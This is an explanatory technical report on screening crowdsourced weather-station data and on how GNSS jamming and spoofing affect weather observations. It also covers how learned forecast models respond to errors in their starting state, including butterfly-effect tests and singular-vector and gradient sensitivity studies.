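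The outdoor unit of a Netatmo station has a small aluminium case without the ventilated screen that protects an official thermometer, so direct sun heats the case and the air inside it. Some owners also put the outdoor unit against a warm wall, under a roof, or indoors. If an owner does not set the station's location properly, the system may infer it from the internet connection, which can put the station in the wrong district and give several stations the same coordinates.

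Netatmo's rain gauge uses a tipping bucket, a small container that empties each time it collects about a tenth of a millimetre of rain. Leaves or insects can block the funnel, so the gauge records no rain during a downpour. A garden sprinkler, or an owner rinsing the gauge, can make it record heavy rain under a clear sky.

| Fault | What the data look like | What usually gives it away |
|---|---|---|
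| Sun on the sensor | Too warm for part of the day | Nearby stations in the shade |
| Sensor indoors | Too warm in winter, with little change from day to night | Poor correlation with the rest of the city |
| Wrong coordinates | Plausible weather for another place | Several stations at one point; a mismatch with the supposed neighbours |
| Blocked rain gauge | Zero during rain | Neighbours that report rain |
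| Sprinkler or cleaning | A short, extreme burst | Neighbours that report none |

The platforms that collect the data add errors of their own. De Vos, Leijnse and colleagues (2017), in *The potential of urban rainfall monitoring with crowdsourced automatic weather stations in Amsterdam*, tested three Netatmo gauges in an experimental setup and found their performance promising. They then looked at 63 private stations of various makes in Amsterdam and found that rounding and reporting thresholds on the online platforms had distorted the data, most of all in light rain. The correlation with radar rainfall estimates adjusted to official gauges was 0.48 over five-minute intervals. It was higher for hourly totals, at 0.60, because adding up the readings averages out part of the error.

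### Screening temperatures without a reference

A weather service can compare a private thermometer with a good official one if there is one nearby, which is rare in cities. It can also compare the private thermometer with a forecast, as ECMWF does with its background forecast. But a forecast on a coarse grid does not resolve a single street or a small valley, which is where private stations are useful.

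Napoly, Grassmann and colleagues (2018), in *Development and Application of a Statistically-Based Quality Control for Crowdsourced Air Temperature Data*, use the crowd itself as the reference. Their software, CrowdQC, assumes that most stations in a city are roughly right most of the time. It has four main steps:

1. It discards stations that share identical coordinates.
2. For each hour, it adjusts the readings for height and compares each one with the median of all stations. It rejects a reading more than about 2.3 robust standard deviations below the median or 1.6 above it.
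3. It drops a station's whole month if step 2 rejected more than a fifth of the readings.
4. It drops the month if the station's readings have a correlation below 0.9 with the city's median.

The limits in step 2 are tighter on the warm side because sunlight, nearby walls and indoor placement raise readings. "Robust" means that a few extreme values barely affect the calculated spread. If the city's median is 10 °C and the spread is 1 K, the software accepts readings from 7.7 °C to 11.6 °C. A sensor in a heated hallway at 20 °C fails step 2. A sensor in a cellar that stays at 11 °C day and night can pass step 2 for much of a mild month, but it fails step 4 because its readings do not follow the weather.

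Step 2 is so strict that it also rejects good readings. Even if every station worked perfectly and the readings followed a normal distribution, it would reject 6% of them, including some from hollows that really are cold and squares that really are hot.

Napoly and colleagues tested the method on Netatmo data from Berlin and Toulouse from July 2016 to June 2017, using professional networks in both cities for comparison. It was good at finding stations that were in the sun or badly placed. The average of a group of nearby stations was also closer to the professional readings than a single station's reading. But the private stations that passed still read too warm on the whole, particularly for the daily minimum. Many of them stand close to buildings, which give off heat at night, so their median is also too high.

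Fenner, Bechtel and colleagues (2021) extended the package in *CrowdQC+*. Comparison with a city-wide median can miss a balcony station that is in the sun for only an hour each morning, so the new version also compares each station with others nearby, by default at least five within 3 km. It can also correct for the lag of a thermometer in a metal case when the air temperature changes quickly. In year-long tests in Amsterdam and Toulouse, the data that passed CrowdQC+ were closer to professional measurements than the data that passed the original CrowdQC.

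MET Norway, the Norwegian weather service, needed quality control of station observations that would work every hour across a mountainous country. Båserud, Lussana and colleagues (2020) describe the result in *TITAN automatic spatial quality control of meteorological in-situ observations*. TITAN runs a series of tests, from simple limits on plausible values to comparisons with neighbouring stations. An isolation test marks stations with too few neighbours for these comparisons.

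The most elaborate one, the spatial consistency test, estimates the temperature at a station twice. One estimate, $x_a$, uses all the stations in the area, including the one under test. The other, $x_{cv}$, leaves that station out. Both allow for the change of temperature with height. If the station reports $y$, its score is

$$s = \frac{(y - x_a)(y - x_{cv})}{\sigma_o^2}$$

where $\sigma_o^2$ is the error variance of the observations, which the software estimates from the same group of stations. Suppose the neighbours imply 12 °C, the station reports 17 °C, and including it raises the estimate to 13.5 °C. With an error variance of 1 K², the score is 3.5 × 5, or 17.5. A station only 1 K too warm would score 0.7. The software rejects readings above a threshold and repeats the calculation without them, so that one bad station does not make its neighbours look wrong.

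Båserud and colleagues state that a flagged reading may be accurate. If cold air collects in a hollow with a single thermometer, there are too few stations nearby to tell the cold air from a fault. The test removes the reading either way, which is acceptable for a map that could not show the hollow properly anyway.

### Screening rain gauges

Temperature varies smoothly enough for a median over several kilometres to be meaningful, but rainfall often doesn't, since it can rain on one street and not the next. De Vos, Leijnse and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Personal Weather Stations to Enable Operational Rainfall Monitoring*, therefore use much looser limits and look for particular faults instead of general disagreement. Their filters compare each gauge with others within 10 km and need at least five such neighbours.

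The filter for blocked gauges flags a gauge that reports zero while the median of its neighbours stays above zero for half an hour. The filter for sprinklers flags a gauge that reports more than 10 mm in five minutes while its neighbours' median is below 0.4 mm. When the median is higher, the limit is 25 times the median. A separate filter excludes a gauge if its correlation with its neighbours over at least the previous two weeks is typically below 0.15, which can happen when its coordinates are wrong. The method also rescales gauges that tend to read low or high.

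A gauge that reports 9 mm in five minutes during a dry spell passes the sprinkler filter, whose limit is 25 times the median, although that would be a violent downpour. A tighter limit would delete some real thunderstorms, which are the events a city most wants its gauges to record.

### What MET Norway gained

*Adopting Citizen Observations in Operational Weather Prediction* (Nipen, Seierstad and colleagues, 2020) describes how MET Norway brought Netatmo temperatures into its public forecasts for Scandinavia, Finland and the Baltic countries. The temperatures are used in post-processing, after the physics-based model has finished, rather than in data assimilation. Every hour, the system compares the latest forecast with the station temperatures, spreads the differences over a map, and corrects the forecast for the coming hours.

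The model's grid is too coarse to represent many of the features that control temperature in Norway, such as cold air trapped in valleys, city heat and a ragged coastline. A few dozen garden thermometers can show that the model is 4 K too warm in a valley at 8 a.m., and it will probably still be too warm there at 9 a.m. Nipen and colleagues found that using such readings clearly improved short-term temperature forecasts, most of all where official stations are sparse. The gain is in the first hours because the current error becomes less useful for predicting later errors.

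They put the success down to redundancy. With up to dozens of stations per square kilometre, MET Norway could discard any reading that looked doubtful, and it treated Netatmo's stations as one network instead of judging each separately.

Conventional assimilation checks observations against a background forecast, but a post-processing correction is designed to move the forecast toward the station readings, so software such as TITAN has to screen out bad readings first. The same kind of correction can be applied to a learned model's output, since the correction needs only a forecast and a set of readings.

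The United States has long collected readings from private weather stations nationwide. The Citizen Weather Observer Program passes them to NOAA's Meteorological Assimilation Data Ingest System (MADIS), which checks them and distributes them with quality flags, so users can decide how strict to be. The MADIS spatial check estimates each reading from those of surrounding stations. If the estimate and the reading disagree, it repeats the estimate, leaving out one neighbour at a time. If leaving out a particular neighbour restores agreement, the check attributes the error to that neighbour and accepts the original station's reading.

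### When neighbours are wrong together

Leaving out one neighbour at a time works well if only one is faulty. If two neighbours share the same error, removing either one leaves the other, and the correct station can still look wrong. Like the buddy check, every method above relies on errors being independent.

Checking a station against its neighbours is much less reliable when many stations share the same fault. Suppose a check rejects any reading far from the median of the station's five nearest neighbours, and each neighbour has a 10% chance of reading several degrees too warm. If the faults are independent, three or more of the five are wrong together only 0.9% of the time. If instead 60% of all stations are the same model, and a software update makes them all read 3 K too warm, the chance that at least three of the five neighbours are that model is 68%. In those places the check would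 reject the correct stations and keep the faulty ones.

Averaging suffers in the same way. If $n$ stations each have an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If 100 stations each have an independent error of 1 K, their average has an error of 0.1 K. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25 with each other, the average has an error of 0.5 K, about the same as for four independent stations. Adding another thousand stations with the same correlation would hardly reduce it.

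Stations often share errors even without a faulty update. On a calm, sunny afternoon, every unshielded sensor in the sun reads warm at the same time. Napoly and colleagues found a nighttime warm bias that most of the stations share. Comparing the stations with each other could not have revealed it, so finding it required data from professional networks.

Snow is the clearest case of neighbouring stations failing in the same way. Private rain gauges are generally unheated, so snow sits in the funnel and they report zero, then record the water when it melts, perhaps on a dry day. During a snowfall, a heated gauge that measures correctly can look faulty because all its neighbours report zero. TITAN has a separate test that sets aside precipitation readings when the temperature is too low for an unheated gauge. The test works because errors in temperature readings are unrelated to blocked funnels.

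Someone who controls several stations can deliberately create a shared error. If a station has five genuine neighbours within range and someone registers six false ones that all report higher values, the median of the eleven is the lowest false reading. The false stations need not exist as hardware if the platform accepts any well-formed report. This would take hundreds of stations in a dense city centre but only a handful in a thinly populated valley, which is where MET Norway gains the most from private data.

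Faulty stations can also go unnoticed when they are in the minority. In the CrowdQC example, with a spread of 1 K, a station can read 1.5 K too warm and still pass if its true temperature equals the city's median. If a third of the stations in a district had this error, none of them would stand out, but a forecast correction based on the district's average would be 0.5 K too warm. The false heat at Charles de Gaulle was easy to notice because it was 5 K, lasted minutes and affected only one thermometer.

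## What do GNSS jamming and spoofing do to weather observations?

A radio transmitter that interferes with satellite navigation can affect every balloon and aircraft for hundreds of kilometres around, often in the same way, whereas a heat source beside a thermometer affects one station. GNSS (global navigation satellite systems) is the general name for GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts, GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou. Their satellites broadcast timed signals, and a receiver uses several of them at once to calculate its position, speed and the time.

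GNSS signals travel more than 20,000 km and reach the ground weaker than thermal noise, so they are easy to disturb. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) explains that a jammer emits enough energy to stop a receiver from processing these signals, while a spoofer transmits imitations that lead the receiver to a wrong position or time. In weather data, jamming mostly causes gaps or poor measurements, while spoofing can attach an ordinary-looking value to the wrong place.

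EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports a notable increase in GNSS jamming and spoofing since 2022, particularly around the Baltic, the Black Sea, the Mediterranean, the Middle East and the Arctic. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, dates a rapid rise in intentional interference to late 2023 and puts the current rate at thousands of events a day. Six countries around the Baltic counted 122,600 flights with interference in northern Europe in the first four months of 2025, according to Charter 97's *Nearly 123,000 Flights In Northern Europe Have Experienced Navigation Problems* (2025). In April, 27.4% of flights were affected. These figures measure how often aircraft encountered interference, and many of those flights may have lost no weather data.

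### How weather observations use satellite navigation

A radiosonde, the instrument package under a weather balloon, measures temperature and humidity but has no wind sensor. The balloon drifts with the air, so most radiosondes measure wind by tracking their own horizontal motion with a GNSS receiver. Some also calculate pressure from their GNSS height. Jamming therefore removes the wind and position data, and sometimes the pressure. Ingleby (2021), of ECMWF, notes that Russia tracks some of its radiosondes by radar, which avoids this weakness but gives occasional wind problems and poor heights when there is no pressure sensor.

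Suppose instead that a spoofer makes a radiosonde calculate the same position for an hour. The reported wind is zero at every height, so the error is as large as the true wind. An error of 30 metres per second is easy to reject. But De Haan (2025), in *The EMADDC system*, found that each component of radiosonde winds typically differs from ECMWF's forecast by about 2.5 metres per second. An error of 8 metres per second is about three times that, so it would pass a limit of five standard deviations.

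Aircraft provide weather data in two main ways. In AMDAR (Aircraft Meteorological Data Relay), the onboard computer sends temperature and wind reports. Mode-S messages are replies to air traffic control, from which EMADDC, a centre at the Dutch weather service, calculates the weather. The wind is the difference between two velocities:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{a}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the aircraft's velocity over the ground, which comes from its navigation system, and $\mathbf{a}$ is its velocity through the air. A small percentage error in ground speed can cause a much larger percentage error in the wind. For example, an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second through the air and 220 over the ground has a tailwind of 20. If interference raises the reported ground speed by 5%, the calculated tailwind rises to 31, an error of 55%.

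Temperature needs no satellite signal. EMADDC derives it from the airspeed $A$ and the Mach number $M$, which is the airspeed divided by the speed of sound:

$$T = \frac{1}{\gamma R_d}\left(\frac{A}{M}\right)^2$$

With $\gamma = 1.4$ and $R_d = 287$ J/(kg K), an airspeed of 230 metres per second and a Mach number of 0.78 give a temperature of 216 K, or −57 °C. A spoofed aircraft can therefore report the right temperature for the air around it but the wrong coordinates. Its reported height stays correct because it comes from a pressure measurement.

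The source of the position in a Mode-S report depends on who collected the message. Air traffic control radars measure the position themselves, so spoofing the aircraft does not change it. Private receivers on the ground use the position the aircraft broadcasts, which normally relies on GNSS. De Haan lists Austria and Romania among the suppliers of radar data, and Israel and Norway among the users of local receivers. Radar data also include a ground speed reported by the aircraft, so the wind calculated from them can still be wrong.

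Radio occultation uses the navigation signals themselves to measure the atmosphere. A satellite in low orbit tracks a GNSS satellite as it rises or sets behind the Earth, and the air in between bends the signal. The amount of bending depends on how the refractivity of the air, $N$, changes with height:

$$N = 77.6\,\frac{p}{T} + 3.73 \times 10^5\,\frac{e}{T^2}$$

Pressure $p$ and water vapour pressure $e$ are in hectopascals, and temperature $T$ is in kelvin. At 1,000 hPa, 288 K and a water vapour pressure of 10 hPa, the two terms are 269 and 45. High up, where there is little water vapour, the second term is close to zero and the bending depends mainly on temperature. Lower down, it also depends on humidity. The radio occultation centre of EUMETSAT, Europe's weather satellite agency, supplies such data to forecast models in near real time (EUMETSAT, 2020).

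A jammer can prevent the receiver from decoding the signal, or leave a measurement too noisy to use. Spoofing an occultation convincingly looks much harder, because the fake signal would have to reproduce the changing delay of one particular satellite's signal, as measured by a receiver moving at more than 7 km per second.

Ground receivers measure humidity from how much the atmosphere delays GNSS signals. Water vapour that would condense into a layer of water 1 mm deep lengthens the signal's path by about 6.5 mm. Jamming leaves a gap in the record. If a spoofer changes the calculated position, the error is obvious because the antenna is fixed at a precisely known position.

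### An aircraft 200 km out of place

Suppose spoofing shifts an airliner's reported position by 200 km, and the temperature at its altitude changes by 0.8 K per 100 km in that direction. The reported temperature is correct for the aircraft's true position but wrong by 1.6 K for its reported position.

De Haan compared more than 1.7 billion Mode-S temperatures from January to March 2024 with ECMWF forecasts made at least nine hours earlier. The table shows how unusual the 1.6 K error would look given the spread of those differences. The last column gives the displacement at which the error reaches five standard deviations, ECMWF's usual rejection limit, if the temperature keeps changing at the same rate.

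| Approximate height | Normal spread (standard deviation) | Size of a 1.6 K error | Displacement needed for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 km | 1.08 K | 1.5 standard deviations | 675 km |
| 3–6 km | 0.83 K | 1.9 | 520 km |
| 6–9 km | 0.77 K | 2.1 | 480 km |
| 9–12 km | 1.04 K | 1.5 | 650 km |
| Above 12 km | 1.24 K | 1.3 | 775 km |

At 9–12 km, where most airliners cruise, about one correct report in eight would differ from the forecast by 1.6 K or more if the differences follow a normal distribution, so a difference of that size gives no grounds for the background check to reject the misplaced report. De Haan found that Mode-S temperatures have errors about 25% larger than AMDAR ones, so the same mistake in an AMDAR report would stand out slightly more, at roughly two standard deviations. The AMDAR figure is more relevant to ECMWF, which assimilates AMDAR temperatures but left out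 the Mode-S ones after finding their effect small and mixed.

The same displacement can affect a wind report much more. On the edge of a jet stream, where the wind might change by 10 metres per second every 100 km, a 200 km shift produces an error of 20 metres per second. That is about seven times the normal spread, so the check would reject the report. In a broad, steady airflow, the error would be small and the report would pass.

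A lone misplaced report does little harm, but spoofing can shift many aircraft in the same direction, so their temperature errors may also have the same sign. Their agreement would make the background look wrong, as with the faulty ground stations described earlier. ECMWF's thinning limits the problem by keeping only one aircraft report every 30 minutes in each 20 hPa-deep box. If forty spoofed aircraft appear at one point and height within half an hour, only one report enters the analysis, though up to twelve could still enter over six hours.

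### What interference has done since 2022

The clearest evidence comes from radio occultation. An earlier study detected interference in measurements from GRAS, the receiver on EUMETSAT's Metop satellites, but found that it did not significantly reduce the quality of the occultations received. The study did not check whether fewer were received. *Assessing the impact of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Radio Occultation Measurements* (Parra Ortega, 2024) used satellite orbits to predict when and where each occultation should occur, then looked for a matching measurement within five minutes of the predicted time.

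She examined at least one month of GRAS data from each year between 2021 and 2024. Missing and degraded occultations clearly increased, particularly over eastern Europe, in places with reported interference linked to the war in Ukraine. In data from September 2022, interference affected some satellite missions more than others. Some degraded occultations clustered in ways that suggested other causes.

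The American company Spire, whose small satellites also measure occultations, had a larger gap. According to GPS World's *A Black Hole in Earth science*, the area without GPS occultations was around the fighting in Ukraine in January 2023, and by December it covered a much wider part of eastern Europe and the Middle East. The article attributes the gap to electronic warfare, but not only to jamming. Operators of navigation satellites often redistribute transmitter power to protect signals in a conflict zone. This can weaken the civilian signals, and if they fall below a quality threshold, the processing software marks the measurement as bad.

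The evidence for balloons is more anecdotal. The Finnish Meteorological Institute launches two weather balloons a day from Sodankylä, in Lapland. The head of its space centre told the broadcaster Yle that positioning had failed "a few times", and Finland suspects Russian jamming, according to The Barents Observer's *Finland suspects Russia jams GPS signals vital for weather balloons*.

Spoofing has given weather balloons false positions in the eastern Mediterranean. Ieropoulos (2024), in *The Impact of GPS Interference in the Middle East*, tracked balloons with a radio receiver from October 2023 to June 2024. On 18 November 2023 he first saw the radiosondes' reported positions cluster at Beirut, separate from the usual scatter of landings in the Mediterranean. He intercepted the transmissions himself, so the data show what the radiosondes broadcast but not whether a weather service passed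 the false positions on to forecast centres. He writes that interference undermines forecast accuracy, but he did not test any forecasts.

Aircraft data provide the best evidence that bad reports can reach a forecast centre. On 8 May 2025, ECMWF began routinely assimilating Mode-S winds from outside Europe as well as within it. The new data come through EMADDC from the receivers of the flight-tracking company Flightradar24. ECMWF found that GPS interference caused gaps over parts of eastern Europe and the Middle East. It also found "occasional bad data that was not detected". Ingleby's December 2025 poster, *Global Mode-S aircraft winds improving low latitude forecasts*, maps wind departures at an altitude of about 12 km. Ingleby attributes unusually large departures at some points in eastern Europe to GPS jamming.

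In ECMWF's trials from October 2024 to January 2025, the number of aircraft winds used per day rose from 691,000 to 1,695,000. Twelve-hour wind forecasts improved by up to about 8%, mostly in the tropics. The effect over Europe was neutral because ECMWF already used Mode-S winds there. The data were useful overall despite some interference, but the trials did not measure how much better the forecasts would have been without it.

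There is less evidence about ground receivers. GPSPATRON, which makes interference monitors, and Gdynia Maritime University recorded 84 hours of interference, mostly jamming, over six months at one site on Poland's Baltic coast (GPSPATRON's *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea*). That is about 2% of the time. The project measured radio signals and did not examine humidity data.

None of these investigations isolates the effect of interference on forecast accuracy. To do that, a centre would have to run the same forecasts with and without the affected reports, and separately estimate the value of reports that never arrived.

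### How centres find and exclude the affected data

EMADDC discards Mode-S reports with implausible ground speeds, including those below 50 knots or above 850. It also checks whether an aircraft's successive positions are consistent. Fewer than 1% of reports fail the position check, compared with 16% removed because the aircraft is banking. The failure rate doesn't measure interference, because other faults can also cause failures and a smooth false track might pass.

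EMADDC also keeps a list of approved aircraft. It compares each aircraft's data with ECMWF forecasts over 14 days and excludes that aircraft's temperatures if the standard deviation of the differences exceeds 1.23 K. This check is good at finding faulty sensors but can miss brief spoofing. If an aircraft's standard deviation is normally 0.95 K and one report in twenty has the 1.6 K error from the example, the standard deviation rises only to about 1.01 K.

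Aircraft broadcast an estimate of their position quality along with their positions. This estimate changes when interference disrupts navigation, so Felux (2023) proposes using it to identify affected regions. De Haan writes that EMADDC intends to add information on positional accuracy to its observations. However, a high reported quality would not rule out spoofing, because fake signals can be consistent with one another.

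After EMADDC's checks, the reports go through ECMWF's background check. The rule against false calm reports from aircraft, described earlier, would also reject some spoofed winds. ECMWF temporarily rejects balloon data with persistent wind-direction biases and informs the provider, according to ECMWF's *Diagnostics of radiosonde uncertainties*.

A missing report has no value to compare with the background, so the check is to compare the number of reports with the number expected. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) describes how ECMWF's automatic monitoring detected a drop in Russian radiosonde reports in January 2015. A budget cut had halved the number of launches, so a drop in the count does not identify jamming on its own. For occultations, the expected number changes with the satellites' orbits, and Parra Ortega's predictions provide it.

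Occultation receivers can also detect the interference. *GNSS Signal Jamming as Observed From Radio Occultation* (Wu, 2024) describes a method to monitor jamming from the radio power that the receivers record, and reports a significant increase in jamming in recent years. Receiver manufacturers are also adding protection, including signal authentication and filters that remove interference before processing.

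Weather observations may come to depend even more on satellite navigation. Ingleby reports that ECMWF is studying whether to use GNSS altitudes from aircraft, which appear to be more accurate than those derived from pressure. If it does, spoofing could give a report the wrong height as well as the wrong position.

No published study appears to have run a learned forecast model on jammed or spoofed weather observations, either directly or through an analysis that included them, so their effect on learned forecasts is unknown.

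## How do learned models respond to accidental errors in their starting state?

Until someone runs a learned model on jammed or spoofed reports, the closest evidence comes from researchers who change the gridded starting state and compare the forecast with one from the unchanged state. These changes bypass quality control and data assimilation, so they represent the error that remains in an analysis after both. Most of these researchers were studying how far ahead weather can be forecast or why learned models break down in long runs, so they rarely discuss faulty observations.

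### How fast small errors grow

Researchers measure error growth by running a model many times from slightly different starting states and tracking how far the winds drift apart. The usual measure is difference kinetic energy (DKE):

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the east-west and north-south winds at one point, and var is the variance across the set of forecasts. The values are then averaged over the globe. If each wind component has a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, the DKE is 18 m²/s². DKE depends on the square of the differences, so a starting error one-tenth the size gives one-hundredth the DKE.

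In a physics-based model, a tiny error first grows in thunderstorms and other convection, where air can overturn within an hour. Gravity waves then carry it outwards, and over the following days it alters cyclones and jet streams. The smaller the starting error, the faster it grows at first. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, which is a stronger claim than the popular version, that a small cause eventually has a large result.

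Suppose an error takes one day to spread from features 200 km across to features 400 km across, and that each doubling in size takes 0.63 times as long as the next, a ratio from turbulence theory. An error that starts in 100 km features then reaches 400 km in 1.6 days. One that starts in infinitely small features takes 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …, or 2.7 days, so confining the starting error to features smaller than 100 km adds at most 1.1 days of useful forecast. If errors instead doubled every two days whatever their size, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would add about 20 days.

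### The missing butterfly effect

In 2023 Selz and Craig compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German weather service's physics-based model. ICON strongly amplified tiny errors. According to the summary in Winkler and Denhard's *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025), the growth rate in Pangu-Weather did not depend on the size of the starting error. Pangu-Weather is still chaotic because small differences grow, but they never grow as fast as the smallest ones do in ICON.

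Selz and Craig extended the test to other designs in 2026. According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, the effect was missing from all of them. The designs included Microsoft's Aurora; Google DeepMind's GenCast, which generates an ensemble by refining random noise into forecasts; and NeuralGCM, which combines equations for the large-scale flow with learned small-scale processes. Some models at first showed fast error growth, but it came from rounding errors in graphics processors and shrank or vanished when the same models ran on ordinary processors.

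*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned ensemble models (GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble form of NeuralGCM) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each learned model made 50 five-day forecasts starting on 26 June 2021. In weather patterns thousands of kilometres across, the spread of each learned model's forecasts grew realistically and matched ECMWF's from about 12 hours onwards.

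In features about 400 km across, the spread of ECMWF, GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 was at its ceiling from the start and stayed there, so it is hard to judge how fast the three learned models would amplify a smaller error. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of ECMWF's DKE at that scale and did not catch up. The evidence for a missing butterfly effect in this experiment therefore comes mainly from one model on one date. Chen and colleagues also mention a study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that GenCast underestimates growth at the very largest and smallest scales.

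An ensemble that spreads too slowly makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Bülte and colleagues, as summarised by Chen and colleagues, perturbed Pangu-Weather's starting state in three ways, and all three gave too narrow a range of outcomes.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that their largest perturbations grew at similar rates in learned and physics-based models, so a faulty observation that introduces an error comparable to the normal uncertainty of an analysis will probably do about as much harm in either kind. The learned model has an advantage only with far smaller errors, which do the least harm anyway.

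### What coarse training data leaves out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing effect to the training data. A single thunderstorm is too small for ERA5's grid, and it forms and dissipates within the 24 hours between the states used to train the main version of Pangu-Weather. The network therefore learns only the average effect of thunderstorms on the larger flow and doesn't simulate the individual storms in which a tiny error could grow.

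They tested this explanation with Lorenz 96, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere. Its equations have eight slow variables for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. Solved numerically, the equations show the butterfly effect. The researchers trained networks of identical design on either the slow variables alone or all the variables, at intervals of ten, five or one of the solver's time steps.

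Small errors grew fast in networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, at first even faster than in the equations. In networks trained on only the slow variables at the longest interval, errors in those variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the equations, and forecasts of them were better by a factor of about seven. When the fast variables were missing, shortening the interval was not enough to restore the fast error growth.

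Others had attributed the missing butterfly effect in learned models to the analyses used for training, because assimilation keeps pulling those analyses towards new observations. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with PlaSim, a simplified climate model whose output involves no assimilation. Networks trained on 40 simulated years of PlaSim output also lacked the butterfly effect, although PlaSim itself has it.

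A network trained on ERA5 to predict the past stayed skilful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the matching forecast network. Solving the atmosphere's equations backwards fails quickly, because the friction and mixing that normally smooth out small differences amplify them in reverse. The network may have avoided this because its coarse training data has lost most of the small-scale detail that makes the backward equations fail.

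Huawei trained four separate versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, so the effect of step length can be tested on a real forecast model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each version separately, without retraining it, from one date in each month of 2020 and 2021. They added smooth noise of three sizes to the starting states, the smallest a thousandth of the largest. In the 24-hour version, small and large errors grew at the same slow rate. In the 1-hour version, the smallest errors grew much faster and spread from small features to large ones, which is closer to how errors behave in ICON.

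The 1-hour version also made much worse forecasts than the 24-hour version. A forecast is commonly considered useful until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal falls to 0.6. For the pressure pattern about 5 km up, this took 9.3 days with the 24-hour version and 2.0 days with the 1-hour version.

The 1-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its own small errors have more chances to build up. The Pangu-Weather runs cannot separate this effect from that of finer training data, but the Lorenz 96 networks help because some of them differed only in their variables. The 1-hour version also behaves unphysically near the poles, so the main comparison leaves out latitudes beyond 60 degrees. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the 1-hour version.

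Whether slow error growth is a strength remains an open question. Hakim (2025), in slides for a US climate research meeting, argues that if learned models forecast beyond the limit of physics-based ones, small scales may not limit the predictability of the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues instead see slow error growth as a practical advantage that comes from leaving physics out. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on end-to-end forecasting, adds that some learned models slow error growth artificially by smoothing away fine detail, which improves average scores but makes forecasts less realistic.

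### Random errors and the worst error

Noise tests measure a typical response, which can be very different from the worst one. For a small enough change, a forecast model responds almost linearly:

$$\delta_{\text{out}} = A\,\delta_{\text{in}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{in}}$ lists the changes to the starting state, $\delta_{\text{out}}$ lists the resulting changes to the forecast, and $A$ is a matrix that depends on the day's weather. Suppose the state can change in 1,000 independent directions, each a pattern of small changes across the map. The model multiplies one of them by 30 and the other 999 by 0.9. A random error has about the same amount of each pattern, so its typical growth is

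$$\sqrt{\frac{30^2 + 999 \times 0.9^2}{1000}} \approx 1.3$$

An error made up entirely of the one growing pattern becomes 30 times larger. Someone who tested this model only with random noise would conclude that it is nearly insensitive to its starting state.

Such patterns are the singular vectors of $A$, and their growth factors are its singular values. The singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $A^TA$, and the singular values are the square roots of its eigenvalues. The leading singular vector is the starting error that grows most over a chosen period, by a chosen measure of size. Forecasting centres have used singular vectors since the 1990s to choose the starting perturbations of ensembles, because random perturbations often fail to grow.

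Winkler and Denhard, of the German weather service, computed singular vectors for the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. The starting state north of 35°N has about 13 million values, so $A$ is far too large to write out. Their method, which they call Arnoldi singular vectors, needs only ordinary forecasts:

1. Add random noise to the starting state, run the model for a day, and subtract a forecast from the clean state. The difference contains more of the growing patterns than the noise did.
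2. Remove whatever earlier rounds have already covered, rescale the difference, and use it as the next perturbation.
3. After 12 rounds with eight noise patterns each, calculate the singular vectors from a matrix of only 96 by 96 numbers.

The experiment was repeated every day from December 2024 to February 2025. Random noise shrank sharply in the first 24-hour step and took about four days to regain its original size. The singular vectors grew from the start, with their largest wind changes in the jet streams and their largest temperature changes near the ground.

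A variation on the earlier example shows why noise can shrink before it grows. If one pattern in a million quadruples each day and all the others shrink by a tenth each day, a random error is 30% smaller after four days. After five days it is 18% larger than at the start, because the growing pattern now makes up most of the error.

An accidental error in an analysis usually falls between random noise and the worst case. Assimilation spreads the effect of a bad reading over the surrounding area, so an error from a lone buoy enters the analysis as a smooth bump that resembles real weather. A network can filter out noise that varies from one grid point to the next much more easily than such a bump, so tests with that noise may understate the harm. The understatement could be small, though. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared smooth noise with grid-point noise in Pangu-Weather, the spread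 of the winds grew in much the same way.

An accidental error is very unlikely to match the leading singular vector closely, because it could point in millions of other directions. The next section covers harmful patterns that someone computes on purpose, which do not depend on chance.

### Tracing a forecast back to its starting state

Singular vectors show which starting errors grow most overall, while a gradient shows how each starting value affects one chosen result, such as the temperature in Seattle ten days later. Gradients are easy to calculate for learned models because training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the forecast error. The same procedure can find the effect of each starting value. For physics-based models, the equivalent is an adjoint model, which is laborious to build and reliable only for short forecasts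 because it assumes that errors grow linearly.

Vonich and Hakim (2024) studied the June 2021 heatwave in western North America in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*. They ran GraphCast from ERA5, used gradients to calculate how to change the starting state to reduce the forecast error, made a small change, and repeated this many times. They report that this cut ten-day forecast errors over the region by more than 90%. The result was similar when they removed the small-scale part of the changes, and forecasts continued to improve out to about 23 days.

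The method requires knowing how the weather turned out, so it can't improve a live forecast, but it shows how much a ten-day forecast can depend on a well-chosen change to its starting state. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) instead describes using NeuralGCM's gradients to find starting states that make a heatwave more intense.

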